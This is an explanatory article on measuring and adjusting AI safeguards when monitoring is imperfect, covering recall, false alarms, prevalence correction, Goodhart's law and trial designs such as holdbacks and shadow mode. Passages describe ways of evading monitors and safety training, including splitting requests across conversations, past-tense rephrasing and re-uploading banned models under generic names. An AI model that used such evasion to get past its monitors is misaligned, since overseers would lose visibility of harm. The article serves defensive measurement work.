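# Adjusting AI Safeguards Repeatedly When Monitoring Is Imperfect

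## Safeguards, monitors and repeated adjustment

Companies that run general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, use safeguards to stop a system from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. They rarely get these safeguards right the first time. A company releases a system with a safeguard, watches how people use the system, changes the safeguard in response to what it finds, and watches again. Engineers call this a feedback loop. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating up or down. Adjusting AI safeguards is harder because the measurements are poor and because a new safeguard can change the measurements as well as the harm.

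### The parts of the loop

The loop starts with a deployed model, meaning one that customers or the developer's own staff use. A safeguard is any safety intervention on that system. A monitor examines the traffic and flags interactions that look harmful. A decision rule sets which action to take based on the monitor's readings, such as keeping the safeguard, tightening it or taking the model offline. The action produces the next version, and its use generates the next batch of data.

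Some decision rules have been published, at least in outline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule that risk-management standards imply. The developer reassesses the risk after each mitigation, and if the risk is still unacceptable, it adds more mitigations, halts the deployment or recalls the model. Several AI companies have also published if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices build biological weapons, the company adds stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, notes that the companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, although aviation and nuclear power use them. The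 commitments also respond mainly to what a model can do, and they offer little help in deciding whether a drop in weekly flags means that risk has fallen.

A new model version often differs from the last in more than one way. OpenAI released five major updates to its model GPT-4o in roughly the first year after launch. For such an update, staff often test many small training adjustments separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result before release. Those updates concerned personality and helpfulness, but a safety change would presumably be combined with other changes in the same way. If a monitored metric changes after the release, any of the adjustments could have caused it.

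### Kinds of safeguard

Further training changes the model itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3, 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help the model recognise signs of distress and guide people toward real-world support. The company claims that the update reduced responses that fell short of its own standard by 65–80%.

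A filter screens the text that goes into or comes out of a model, without changing the model itself. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers among the tools that detect harmful outputs. An access limit restricts who may use the model. For instance, some companies check their customers' identities and close the accounts of people who use the model for crime.

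The remaining two kinds are a pause and a live monitor that can stop a session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company used both that year. It paused internal access to a long-running model, then later restored access with a monitor that can halt a session and alert the user.

Developers usually stack several safeguards, a practice known as defence-in-depth, so that one may catch what another lets through. Stacking complicates measurement, however, because a monitor that sits behind a filter receives only the traffic that the filter passed.

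### Where the monitoring data come from

Automated classifiers can cover the most traffic. A classifier is a model that scores each piece of text. A developer might run one over every incoming prompt to flag attempts to get around the safeguards.

Model-based reviewers are language models that read and judge an interaction. One example is a chain-of-thought monitor, which looks for signs of a harmful plan in the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

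In a human audit, trained people read a sample of conversations. An audit for signs of suicidal thinking, for example, needs a written standard that two readers would apply in the same way. OpenAI writes detailed guides of this kind, which it calls taxonomies, and uses them to track a model's performance before and after deployment. Audits are slow and expensive, but they are valuable because a random sample includes conversations that nothing else flagged.

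User reports come from people outside the company. A bug bounty programme is an organised version in which the company rewards people who find and report weaknesses. Because people choose whether to report, the number of reports is a poor measure of how common a problem is.

Incident reports document cases in which an AI system has already caused harm, directly or indirectly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, sets requirements for such reporting. These reports provide the most direct evidence of harm, but they tend to arrive later than other monitoring evidence.

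Nobody has settled how to monitor AI systems and adjust their safeguards well. In three workshops and a literature review, the US standards agency NIST (2026) found repeated calls for guidance on even basic methods, such as field studies and incident monitoring.

### Four rates and one week of traffic

Four quantities are enough to describe what a monitor does.

- The **true harm rate** (h) is the share of interactions in which the harm of interest occurs, whether or not anyone detects it.
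- The **monitored rate** (m) is the share of interactions that the monitor flags.
- **Recall** (s) is the share of harmful interactions that the monitor flags.
- The **false-alarm rate** (f) is the share of harmless interactions that the monitor flags.

Every flag falls either on a harmful interaction or on a harmless one, so the four fit together in one line:

m = s × h + f × (1 − h)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a service handles one million conversations in a week and 0.2% of them are harmful (h). The monitor flags 80% of the harmful conversations (s) and 0.05% of the harmless ones (f). It therefore flags 1,600 of the 2,000 harmful conversations and 499 of the 998,000 harmless ones.

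| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 499 | 997,501 | 998,000 |
| Total | 2,099 | 997,901 | 1,000,000 |

The developer gets about 2,100 flags, so m is about 0.21%. This is close to the true harm rate only because the monitor's errors happen to nearly cancel. It missed 400 harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 499 harmless ones, and next week these numbers could differ more.

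The errors also differ in how easily the developer can find them. Staff can read the 2,099 flagged conversations and work out that about 76% are real. The 400 missed ones are among the 997,901 unflagged conversations, roughly one in every 2,500. Staff who audited 5,000 unflagged conversations would find two of them on average. Recall is therefore much harder to estimate than the share of flags that are real.

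A test score cannot substitute for h either. OpenAI built its new mental health evaluations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Such a test can show that one model does better than another on hard cases, but not how often harm occurs among ordinary users.

### Four ways in which monitoring falls short

Some harm goes undetected because it looks like ordinary use. Signs of risk can be subtle, as OpenAI says of conversations about self-harm, and may be spread across many messages. In other cases, people evade detection deliberately. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person who asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch, and in another which wires to touch together. Each question is fairly innocent, so a monitor that scores conversations one at a time has nothing to flag.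 The example also shows a weakness in the definition of h. The harm comes from the two conversations together, so a developer has to decide what counts as one interaction before counting the harmful ones.

Determined attackers make the problem worse. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure is for safeguards rather than monitors, and newer models may do better, but it is a reason to doubt that a monitor's recall measured on ordinary users would hold for people trying to avoid detection.

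False alarms waste reviewers' time and interrupt people who did nothing wrong. They matter most when the harm is rare, and OpenAI describes the mental health conversations that raise safety concerns as extremely rare. If h in the illustration falls to 0.02% and the monitor stays the same, the week contains 200 harmful conversations. The monitor flags 160 of them, along with about 500 harmless ones, so about three in four flags are false. If a new safeguard then halved the true harm rate, the total would fall from about 660 flags to about 580, a drop of only 12%, which could easily be mistaken for random variation.

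Data about harm can arrive well after the harm occurs. Some risks become clear only after many messages, and somebody may have to notice the damage and trace it back to the system before filing an incident report. Suppose that user reports take ten days to arrive and that the developer changes its safeguard every week. By the time a report arrives, the version that caused the complaint has been replaced. Unless the developer records which version each user had, it will attribute the old safeguard's failures to the new one. Harm also continues during the delay, at a rate of 2,000 conversations a week in the first example.

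Coverage is partial because some use happens where the developer has no monitor, and harm from that use does not enter m. The clearest case is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues note that such use is harder to monitor and that outsiders can remove the safeguards more easily. Use inside the developer's own offices can also be hidden, at least from the public. The most advanced systems often go to staff first, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that far less is known about how companies make those internal deployment decisions than about public releases.

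### Why developers deploy in stages

Developers cannot rely on finding every fault before release, even though monitoring afterwards is imperfect. As OpenAI puts it, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". People write a test suite in advance, so it contains the failures they thought of. Users then bring requests, languages, tools and purposes that the test writers did not expect, and some of the harmful behaviour first appears during that use.

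Bengio and colleagues collect evidence that tests of AI systems are incomplete. In one experiment, researchers got past a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. In another, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Both results show that existing tests missed something a different test could find, but they do not prove that no test could ever be complete. That stronger claim is based on the variety of possible uses, and it seems hard to deny for a system that people can ask anything.

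Rare failures pose a separate difficulty. A suite of 10,000 prompts would have about a 90% chance of never triggering a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, even if the prompts perfectly resembled real traffic. A week of one million conversations would produce about ten such failures.

So developers release in stages. They might begin with staff or a small group of users, watch what happens, and widen access if the results look acceptable. A fault that surfaces early then reaches fewer people, and the developer can still change the safeguard or withdraw the model. The drawback is that real people encounter the faults. Keeping the first stage small limits how many people are exposed but makes faults easier to miss. A first stage of 10,000 conversations would miss the failure in the last example as often as the test suite did. It can reveal other faults because real users do things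 the tests didn't plan for, but they have fewer chances to do so in a small stage.

Staging also depends on being able to go back. A company can restrict a model within hours if it serves the model through its own website, but it cannot recall model weights once it has published them.

Staging depends above all on the monitor, because the developer decides whether to widen access based on the monitoring results from the previous stage. Suppose that the developer in the first example tightens a filter, and the weekly count drops from 2,100 flags to 1,500. There may be less harm, but the monitor may also be missing more of it or raising fewer false alarms, or a different set of people may have used the service that week. The developer observes only m and has to estimate h, s and f. When the monitored rate falls after a change, what can the developer conclude, and what should it do next?

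## How a safeguard changes the number used to judge it

A new safeguard may change harm, recall and the false-alarm rate at the same time. Simple algebra shows how much the developer can learn from the flag count alone.

### What a change in flags consists of

The starting point is the equation for the monitored rate:

m = s × h + f × (1 − h)

If those rates change by small amounts, the monitored rate changes by approximately

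Δm ≈ (s − f)Δh + hΔs + (1 − h)Δf

Here Δ means "the change in", and h, s and f are the values before the change.

The term (s − f)Δh is the effect of a change in the harmful share of traffic. When a harmful conversation becomes harmless, the chance that the monitor flags it drops from s to f. The term hΔs is the effect of a change in recall, which matters only for harmful traffic. The term (1 − h)Δf is the effect of a change in the false-alarm rate, which applies to harmless traffic.

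Because harm is rare, these effects differ greatly in size. The illustrative service has one million conversations a week, of which 2,000 are harmful. If recall falls by one percentage point, the monitor raises 20 fewer flags. If the false-alarm rate rises by one percentage point, it raises almost 10,000 more. Even a rise from 0.05% to 0.13% would add about 800 flags, enough to hide a halving of harmful conversations. Such a rise could happen if further training made the model add safety warnings to its answers and the classifier mistook the warnings for dangerous content.

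### Two safeguards with the same flag count

Suppose the developer introduces one of two safeguards (the numbers are again invented). Safeguard A halves the harm and leaves recall at 80%. Safeguard B leaves the harm unchanged and cuts recall to 40%, perhaps because the model now phrases its harmful answers in ways the classifier rarely recognises.

| | Before | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|---|
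| True harm rate (h) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Recall (s) | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Harmful and flagged | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless but flagged | 499 | 500 | 499 |
| Total flags | 2,099 | 1,300 | 1,299 |
| Harmful but not flagged | 400 | 200 | 1,200 |

The developer sees about 1,300 flags under either safeguard, and about 62% of the flagged conversations are actually harmful in both cases, so reading them does not help tell the safeguards apart. The unflagged traffic differs, with 200 harmful conversations under safeguard A and 1,200 under safeguard B. An audit of 5,000 unflagged conversations would find, on average, one harmful conversation under A and six under B, but reviewers often don't check unflagged conversations. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* describes the same habit in medicine, where usually only people who have already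 tested positive get the confirming test.

There were only 499 false alarms to begin with, so they cannot account for the whole drop of 800 in the flag count. At least 300 of the missing flags must have been on harmful conversations, which either no longer happen or no longer trigger the monitor.

### The prevalence correction

A developer that knows its monitor's error rates can improve on the raw count by solving the identity for h:

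h = (m − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied the correction to AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. They estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, which contains answers that both humans and the judge have graded.

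The correction works for safeguard A. The monitored rate is 0.13%, so the estimated harm rate is (0.13% − 0.05%) / (80% − 0.05%), or 0.1%. If the developer still assumes 80% recall under safeguard B, the same calculation gives 0.1% again, but the true harm rate is 0.2%. Using the new recall of 40% would give the correct rate, but the developer has no reason to change the recall figure unless it measures recall again.

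Experiments with AI judges have covered both situations. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) changed the share of good answers between the calibration set and the test set while the judge's error rates stayed the same, as under safeguard A. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points. A bias of 0.7 points is small for a typical benchmark, but it would be more than three times the harm rate in the illustration.

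Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the correction did much worse when the judge's error rates differed between two models that answered biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the error larger. The corrected scores put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points that still made the estimate look precise.

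Fiedler explains that the correction divides by s − f, so a mismatch in the error rates distorts the result more when the judge is poor. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. These results came from benchmark questions, not a live service, but a developer that trains its model further and keeps the old calibration also assumes that the judge grades the new model as well as it graded the old one.

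### How a safeguard can move the number

The developer wants a real reduction in harm, and OpenAI's mental health update may have achieved one. But the company's claimed improvement depends on grading, so it is accurate only if the grading caught the same share of bad responses before and after the update.

Harm can also continue in a form that the monitor misses, or users can take it to another service. Both happened after Civitai, a website for sharing AI models that generate images, banned models made to depict real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified over 34,000 downloadable model variants intended to generate images of identifiable people, the great majority on Civitai. The site banned such models in May 2025, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, the news site 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

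Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Users had already begun to organise an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that over 5,000 of the deleted models soon reappeared on Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models. The copies had generic names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. People located them through a separate website that matched each deleted model to its copies. The reporter found the 5,000 using a researchers' spreadsheet of deleted models, a method that may have missed other copies.

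A count of such models on Civitai would therefore have overstated the ban's effect by at least a tenth. A monitor that searched Hugging Face for celebrities' names would have missed the rest of what happened. In 2026 the nonprofit AI Forensics found tools for making sexual deepfakes on Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, but this does not show that they came from Civitai.

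Displacement can mislead even a developer whose monitor is perfect. If harmful users leave, the harm rate on the service falls and the monitor correctly shows it, but the developer would be wrong to conclude that there is less harm in the world. The rate can also be distorted when harmless users leave. In the illustration, if a strict filter drove away 200,000 of them, the same 2,000 harmful conversations would make up 0.25% of traffic instead of 0.2%, and the safeguard would appear to have made things worse.

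Some users stay and rephrase their requests. As the past-tense experiment suggests, they may not need much skill to find a wording that works. If the new wording also gets past the monitor, harm continues and the monitor's recall falls.

A change in traffic after a safeguard could also have an unrelated cause, such as the start of the school year. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, separate changes that a deployed model causes from changes with other causes. They point out that standard tools for detecting shifts in data cannot make this distinction. Their own detector varies the model's outputs and checks whether the traffic responds, much like the randomised comparisons that can isolate a safeguard's effect. They tested it on data with model-caused shifts built in, because they knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected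 such a shift.

Blocked interactions create a different gap, because nobody sees how they would have ended. When OpenAI's live monitor halts a session, for example, the model might have gone on to cause damage or might have finished the task safely. A filter that blocks 3,000 conversations in a week may have prevented 3,000 harms or none. If the developer counts every block as a prevented harm, a filter that refuses more innocent requests will look more effective.

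Finally, the developer may change what people report or how reviewers label it. Civitai's new policy turned tens of thousands of permitted models into rule violations, so a count of violations would have jumped that day even though the models were the same. Hugging Face had no rule explicitly forbidding models of real people, so a copy of the same model could count as a violation on Civitai but not on Hugging Face.

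Changing the review form can also shift reviewers' labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its form showed human labellers the AI judge's verdict, which pulls their labels toward it. If a developer changed its form to show reviewers the monitor's verdict, they would probably agree with the monitor more often. The monitor's estimated recall would then rise even though the monitor had not improved.

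### Noise, Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Ordinary measurement noise is the part of a result that comes from chance. A count of about 2,100 flags would typically vary by around 46 from week to week if conversations were independent, so a drop of 800 is far too large to be chance. A small calibration set can add much more noise. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied the prevalence correction to film recommendations and estimated one of the judge's error rates from three labelled examples. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

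More labels would solve that problem, but more flags would not help the developer tell safeguard A from safeguard B. After a year, the developer would know the monitored rate very precisely, and both explanations would still fit. In statistical terms, the safeguard's effect on harm is not identifiable from the monitored rate alone.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975) discussed Britain's troubled experience with the approach its monetary authorities adopted in 1971. Goodhart's original statement was that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds that the law is about real regularities, which held under the institutions of the time, and not about patterns that were flukes from the start. Many people now use the law more broadly. *Categorizing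 Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies it to cases where people optimise a metric so hard that further optimisation stops helping or does damage.

The link between flags and harm is such a regularity, and a developer that keeps choosing safeguards because they lower the monitored rate puts pressure on it. But safeguard B can mislead the developer the first time, even if the developer chose it for unrelated reasons and without looking at the flags. Goodhart's law also does not specify how the link will fail, whereas the decomposition shows that any gap between the change in flags and the change in harm must come from recall, false alarms or both.

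In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of statistical models of the economy to predict the effects of new policies. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is that these models describe people's decisions, which depend partly on their expectations, and that those expectations depend on policy. Therefore "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

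One of Lucas's examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, businesses produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they partly mistake a general rise for a rise in the price of their own goods. As long as average inflation stays the same, higher inflation consistently goes with higher output in the data. If a government tries to exploit this by raising inflation permanently, businesses come to expect it and the extra output disappears. Lucas accepted that the models he was criticizing forecast well in the short term, but denied that this was evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy.

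His argument fits the users who rephrase their requests or leave Civitai for Hugging Face, but recall can also fall for other reasons. Further training might change how a model words its harmful answers while every user behaves exactly as before. Some econometricians doubt that changed expectations explain most failures of economic models, and they blame other shifts. Similarly, a developer should not assume that users adapted just because its monitor stopped working.

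Lucas thought that people's responses would be easier to predict if governments announced clear rules and followed them. That may work for ordinary users of an AI service, who can learn what it allows. It is harder to recommend when users want to evade a monitor, since they would learn from a precise announcement what to avoid.

### When harm and recall fall together

Safeguards A and B are extreme cases, and many real safeguards probably do some of both. Suppose safeguard C is a filter that looks for the same obvious signs of harm as the monitor. It blocks 1,000 of the 1,600 harmful conversations the monitor would have flagged and none of the 400 it would have missed. Of the 1,000 harmful conversations that remain, the monitor flags 600. The true harm rate has halved, and recall has dropped from 80% to 60% because the remaining cases are harder to spot.

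The monitor now raises about 1,100 flags. A developer who still uses the old recall in the prevalence correction gets a harm rate of 0.075% and believes harm has fallen by about 63%, when the real cut is 50%. The approximation for Δm also predicts a drop of 1,200 flags instead of the actual 1,000, because it applies the loss of recall to all 2,000 original harmful conversations when only 1,000 are left. Large changes require the exact equation, which has one more term, Δh(Δs − Δf). Here that term adds back the 200 flags.

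This error arose because the filter removed the cases that the monitor was good at finding. The familiar explanations do not apply, since the numbers contain no noise, the developer did not select the filter for its effect on flags, and no user changed their behaviour.

The developer would be right to keep safeguard C if the alternative were no safeguard, but could choose wrongly between C and another safeguard by comparing flag counts. Suppose that safeguard D prevents 60% of all harmful conversations, whether obvious or subtle, so recall stays at 80%. With D, 800 harmful conversations remain each week and the monitor produces about 1,140 flags. With C, 1,000 remain and the monitor produces 1,100 flags. A developer that picks the lower flag count will choose C and accept 25% more harmful conversations. Goodhart's law applies here because the developer is using the flag count to choose between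 safeguards.

The Civitai ban may be a real case of this mixture. Copies with generic names are harder for casual users to find, which could have reduced the number of deepfakes, but they are also harder for monitors to find. 404 Media counted models, not the images people made with them. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how common and severe harms such as non-consensual intimate imagery are remain limited, so it is difficult to tell how large each effect was.

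A rough estimate of recall can still be useful. If the false-alarm rate has not changed, 1,100 flags a week are consistent with a harm rate of 0.075% at 80% recall, 0.1% at 60%, 0.2% at 30% or 0.3% at 20%. Harm has fallen from its original 0.2% only if recall is still above 30%. A developer could check this with a fairly imprecise measurement, but would need a much more precise one to work out how far harm has fallen or to choose between safeguards C and D.

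## Estimating the effect of a safeguard

To estimate a safeguard's effect, a developer needs to know what the harm rate would have been over the same period without it. This is true even if the developer can measure harm perfectly. Suppose reviewers read every conversation and find that the true harm rate fell from 0.2% to 0.15% in the week after a new filter went live. The filter may have caused the fall, or harm may have been falling anyway.

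### Harm with and without the safeguard

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Every conversation has two of them. Y(1) is 1 if harm would occur with the safeguard and 0 if it would not, and Y(0) is the same for the conversation without the safeguard. Averaging each over all the conversations in a period gives two harm rates, h(1) and h(0), and the effect of the safeguard is the difference between them:

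effect = h(1) − h(0)

Both rates refer to the same traffic in the same period. If the illustrative week of one million conversations would contain 2,000 harmful ones without a safeguard and 1,000 with it, the effect is −0.1 percentage points. Each conversation either had the safeguard or did not, so the developer can see only one of its two possible outcomes and has to estimate the missing one from other conversations.

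### Why simple comparisons mislead

A before-and-after comparison uses last week's harm rate in place of this week's h(0). This works only if nothing else has changed, but on a large service the users or the model have often changed too.

The comparison is worse when a spike in harm prompted the safeguard. As an invented example, suppose that a service averages 2,000 harmful conversations a week, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 300, and that the developer adds a safeguard whenever the weekly count exceeds 2,500. The weeks above 2,500 average about 2,620, but the weeks that follow them average 2,000, because the high counts were due to chance. A safeguard that did nothing would therefore appear to cut harm by about 24%. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes almost any measure taken in response to an unusually bad week look more effective than it is. Comparing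 the new count with a long-run average instead of the spike removes most of the error, but only if that average has not changed.

Comparing conversations within the same week avoids those problems but can introduce another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chatbot logs to study whether a refusal makes users give up. Users of Koala-13b, an open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. But this gap may partly reflect the prompts themselves, because models mostly refuse risky prompts, and people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. To adjust for this, Kireyev used the randomness in how models choose their words, which can lead the same model to refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. The gap shrank to 3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

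### Three assumptions

A comparison between two groups identifies the effect of a safeguard if three assumptions hold.

Exchangeability means that the groups would have had the same harm rate if they had received the same treatment. It fails if a developer gives a new filter first to accounts that have broken its rules before. The filter might halve the harm rate among those accounts from 1% to 0.5%, but that would still be higher than the 0.1% rate among ordinary accounts. The developer could compare only accounts with similar histories, but this works only if its records contain everything that affects both who gets the filter and how much harm occurs. Kireyev's adjustment could fail in this way if a prompt contained signs of a jailbreak (an attempt to get around the safeguards) that the model detected but his measure of prompt content did not capture. He calculated how strong such a hidden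 factor would have to be to overturn each result. In six of the 13 model-dataset combinations he could measure precisely, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal.

Positivity means that every kind of conversation has some chance of receiving the safeguard and some chance of not receiving it. If a filter always blocks questions about nerve agents, there are no unblocked ones to compare with. Kireyev excluded Llama-2-13b-chat from his main results partly for this reason. It refused 68% of risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the estimated chance of refusal was above 90%. He concludes that the models whose refusals a company most wants to study may have the least informative logs. A developer that tightens its safeguard after every rise in flags also leaves little useful variation in its data.

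The no-interference assumption is that one person's outcome does not depend on whether someone else has the safeguard. Users who share workarounds break this assumption. Suppose that people in the filtered group find a wording that gets past the filter and post it on a forum. People without the filter read the post too, and some of them try a misuse they would not otherwise have thought of. The filter has then indirectly raised harm in the comparison group, so comparing the two groups overstates how much the filter reduces harm.

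Users who open second accounts can cause an even larger error. Suppose 900,000 conversations have the filter, 100,000 do not, and both groups start with a harm rate of 0.2%. The filter prevents no harm, but it annoys some users into moving 5% of the filtered group's harmful conversations to accounts without it. The filtered group now has 1,710 harmful conversations, or 0.19%, and the other group has 290, or 0.29%, so the filter appears to have cut harm by a third. Randomising whole organisations or countries instead of accounts would limit this movement between groups, but it leaves fewer units to compare.

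### Holdback groups

The most direct way to estimate a safeguard's effect is to use a holdback group, a randomly chosen part of traffic that does not receive the new safeguard.

1. Choose what to randomise. This should usually be accounts, because one person's conversations affect each other.
2. Draw 1% of accounts at random and keep them in the holdback group for the whole trial.
3. Turn on the safeguard for everyone else, and otherwise treat the two groups alike.
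4. Have reviewers measure harm in both groups without telling them which group a conversation came from.
5. Subtract the holdback group's harm rate from the other group's.

Random assignment makes the groups exchangeable on average, and because the groups are studied at the same time, a news story or the start of the school year affects both equally. Random assignment also guarantees positivity, but it does not prevent interference.

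The main weakness of a small holdback group is noise. A 1% holdback from the illustrative service contains 10,000 of the week's million conversations. At a harm rate of 0.2%, about 20 of them are harmful, with a standard error of √(10,000 × 0.002 × 0.998), or about 4.5. If the safeguard halves harm, the group with the safeguard will have about 10 harmful conversations per 10,000. The difference of 10 is a little over twice the standard error, so the developer would have only about a 60% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the safeguard cut harm by 10%, the difference would be two conversations, too few to distinguish from chance.

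These calculations assume that conversations are independent, but they often aren't. In one set of logs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Kireyev found that 78% of users' non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Accounting for repeat users made the standard error for that model more than six times larger.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for planning such trials. They study whether a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, and they test this by assigning predictions at random. For two groups of equal size with outcome rates a and b, the estimated minimum size of each group is

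N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

If the harm rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, a trial with about 11,500 conversations per group would detect the difference only about half the time. If they are 0.2% and 0.18%, the same chance of detection requires about 364,000 per group. A developer should therefore plan for more conversations than this. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small to detect with the available number of cases "regions of indistinguishability". For a rare harm, many useful improvements to a safeguard probably fall in such a region. Running the trial for longer helps if the developer fixes the length in advance, because repeated looks at the data make a false result more likely.

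If a safeguard changes the monitor's recall, a larger holdback group does not correct the resulting error. Safeguard B, for example, halved recall and prevented no harm. In a perfectly randomised trial, the monitor would flag 0.21% of the holdback group and 0.13% of the group with the safeguard, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the safeguard worked. Both groups therefore need an audit that does not depend on the monitor.

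Long-running holdouts are common in online experiments and can interfere with other trials. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) examines features that act on a link between two users and stay off if either user is in the holdout group. If 10% of users are held out, the feature would be active on only about 90% of a treated user's links, even in a small experiment, and an uncorrected comparison would understate its effect. A filter on the documents that AI assistants pass between colleagues could have the same problem.

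### Staggered rollouts

In a staggered rollout, every account eventually gets the safeguard, but at different times. For example, the developer might divide accounts into four groups and order them at random. Each week it turns on the safeguard for one more group and compares the groups that have it with those still waiting.

Suppose that each group normally has 500 harmful conversations a week. In the week that the first group gets the filter, its count falls to 420, while the count in each of the three waiting groups rises to 600 because of an unrelated news story. The estimated reduction is 16% if we compare the first group with its own usual count, but 30% if we compare it with the waiting groups.

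The order in which groups get the filter has to be random. If the developer starts with the group that had the worst week, regression to the mean will bias the estimate again. Fewer groups are left waiting each week, until none remain for comparison, so the design is poor at measuring effects that take months to appear. The filter may also do less for the last group than it did for the first, because by then users may have read about ways around it.

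### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the developer runs a new safeguard, such as a filter, on live traffic without letting it act. The developer records which conversations the filter would have blocked, while the existing safeguards handle the traffic as before. Reviewers then read a sample of the conversations it would have blocked and a sample of those it would have let through.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this design for a new version of Anthropic's classifiers. The new system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the previous system. Because the figures come from separate papers, differences in traffic could explain some of the gap. Flag rates also don't measure how many flags were correct.

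Shadow mode is especially good at finding false alarms before they affect anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for a system of AI agents. One of the monitor's rules treated repetitive text as a sign of fabricated content. On its first production run, the rule fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated, and it would have made the same error every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without firing. Those 26 days are good evidence about false alarms but weak evidence about recall, because there may have been nothing to catch.

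A filter in shadow mode does not block requests, so it cannot show how users would react to being blocked, such as by rephrasing a request or moving to another service. The share of harm that the filter would have caught is therefore likely to overstate how much harm it will prevent once users can respond to it.

### Random audits with weights

All of these designs need an estimate of harm that includes conversations the monitor missed. Reading a simple random sample is inefficient when only one conversation in 500 is harmful. A developer can instead audit suspicious conversations at a higher rate, as long as it knows each conversation's chance of selection and corrects for it in the estimate.

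The correction is to weight each audited conversation by one divided by its chance of selection. If the developer reads conversation i with probability qᵢ, and Yᵢ is 1 when that conversation is harmful, the estimated number of harmful conversations is

Σ Yᵢ / qᵢ

with the sum taken over the audited conversations. A harmful conversation that had a 1% chance of selection counts as 100, because on average 99 others like it went unread.

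In the illustrative week, the monitor flagged 2,099 conversations, of which 1,600 were harmful, and missed another 400 harmful ones. Suppose reviewers read half of the flagged conversations and 1% of the rest, about 11,000 conversations. On average, they find 800 harmful conversations among the flagged ones, each counting as 2, and four among the rest, each counting as 100. The estimated number of harmful conversations is then 1,600 + 400 = 2,000, with a standard error of about 200. A simple random sample of the same size would have a standard error of about 420. The weighted audit also gives an estimate of recall, but it is imprecise because it depends on the roughly four harmful conversations found among those the monitor didn't flag.

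The method also requires positivity, which means that every conversation must have a nonzero probability of being selected for audit. If the developer never audits conversations in a language that its reviewers can't read, those conversations have a selection probability of zero, and weighting the audited ones can't correct for their absence.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a thorough audit cannot show how a blocked conversation would have ended. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have missed the court date or committed a crime if released. Developers can therefore train a tool to predict these outcomes only on data from defendants who were released.

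Released defendants may differ from detained ones in ways that no record shows. For instance, a judge might have reacted to something in the courtroom that never entered the data. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such differences leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

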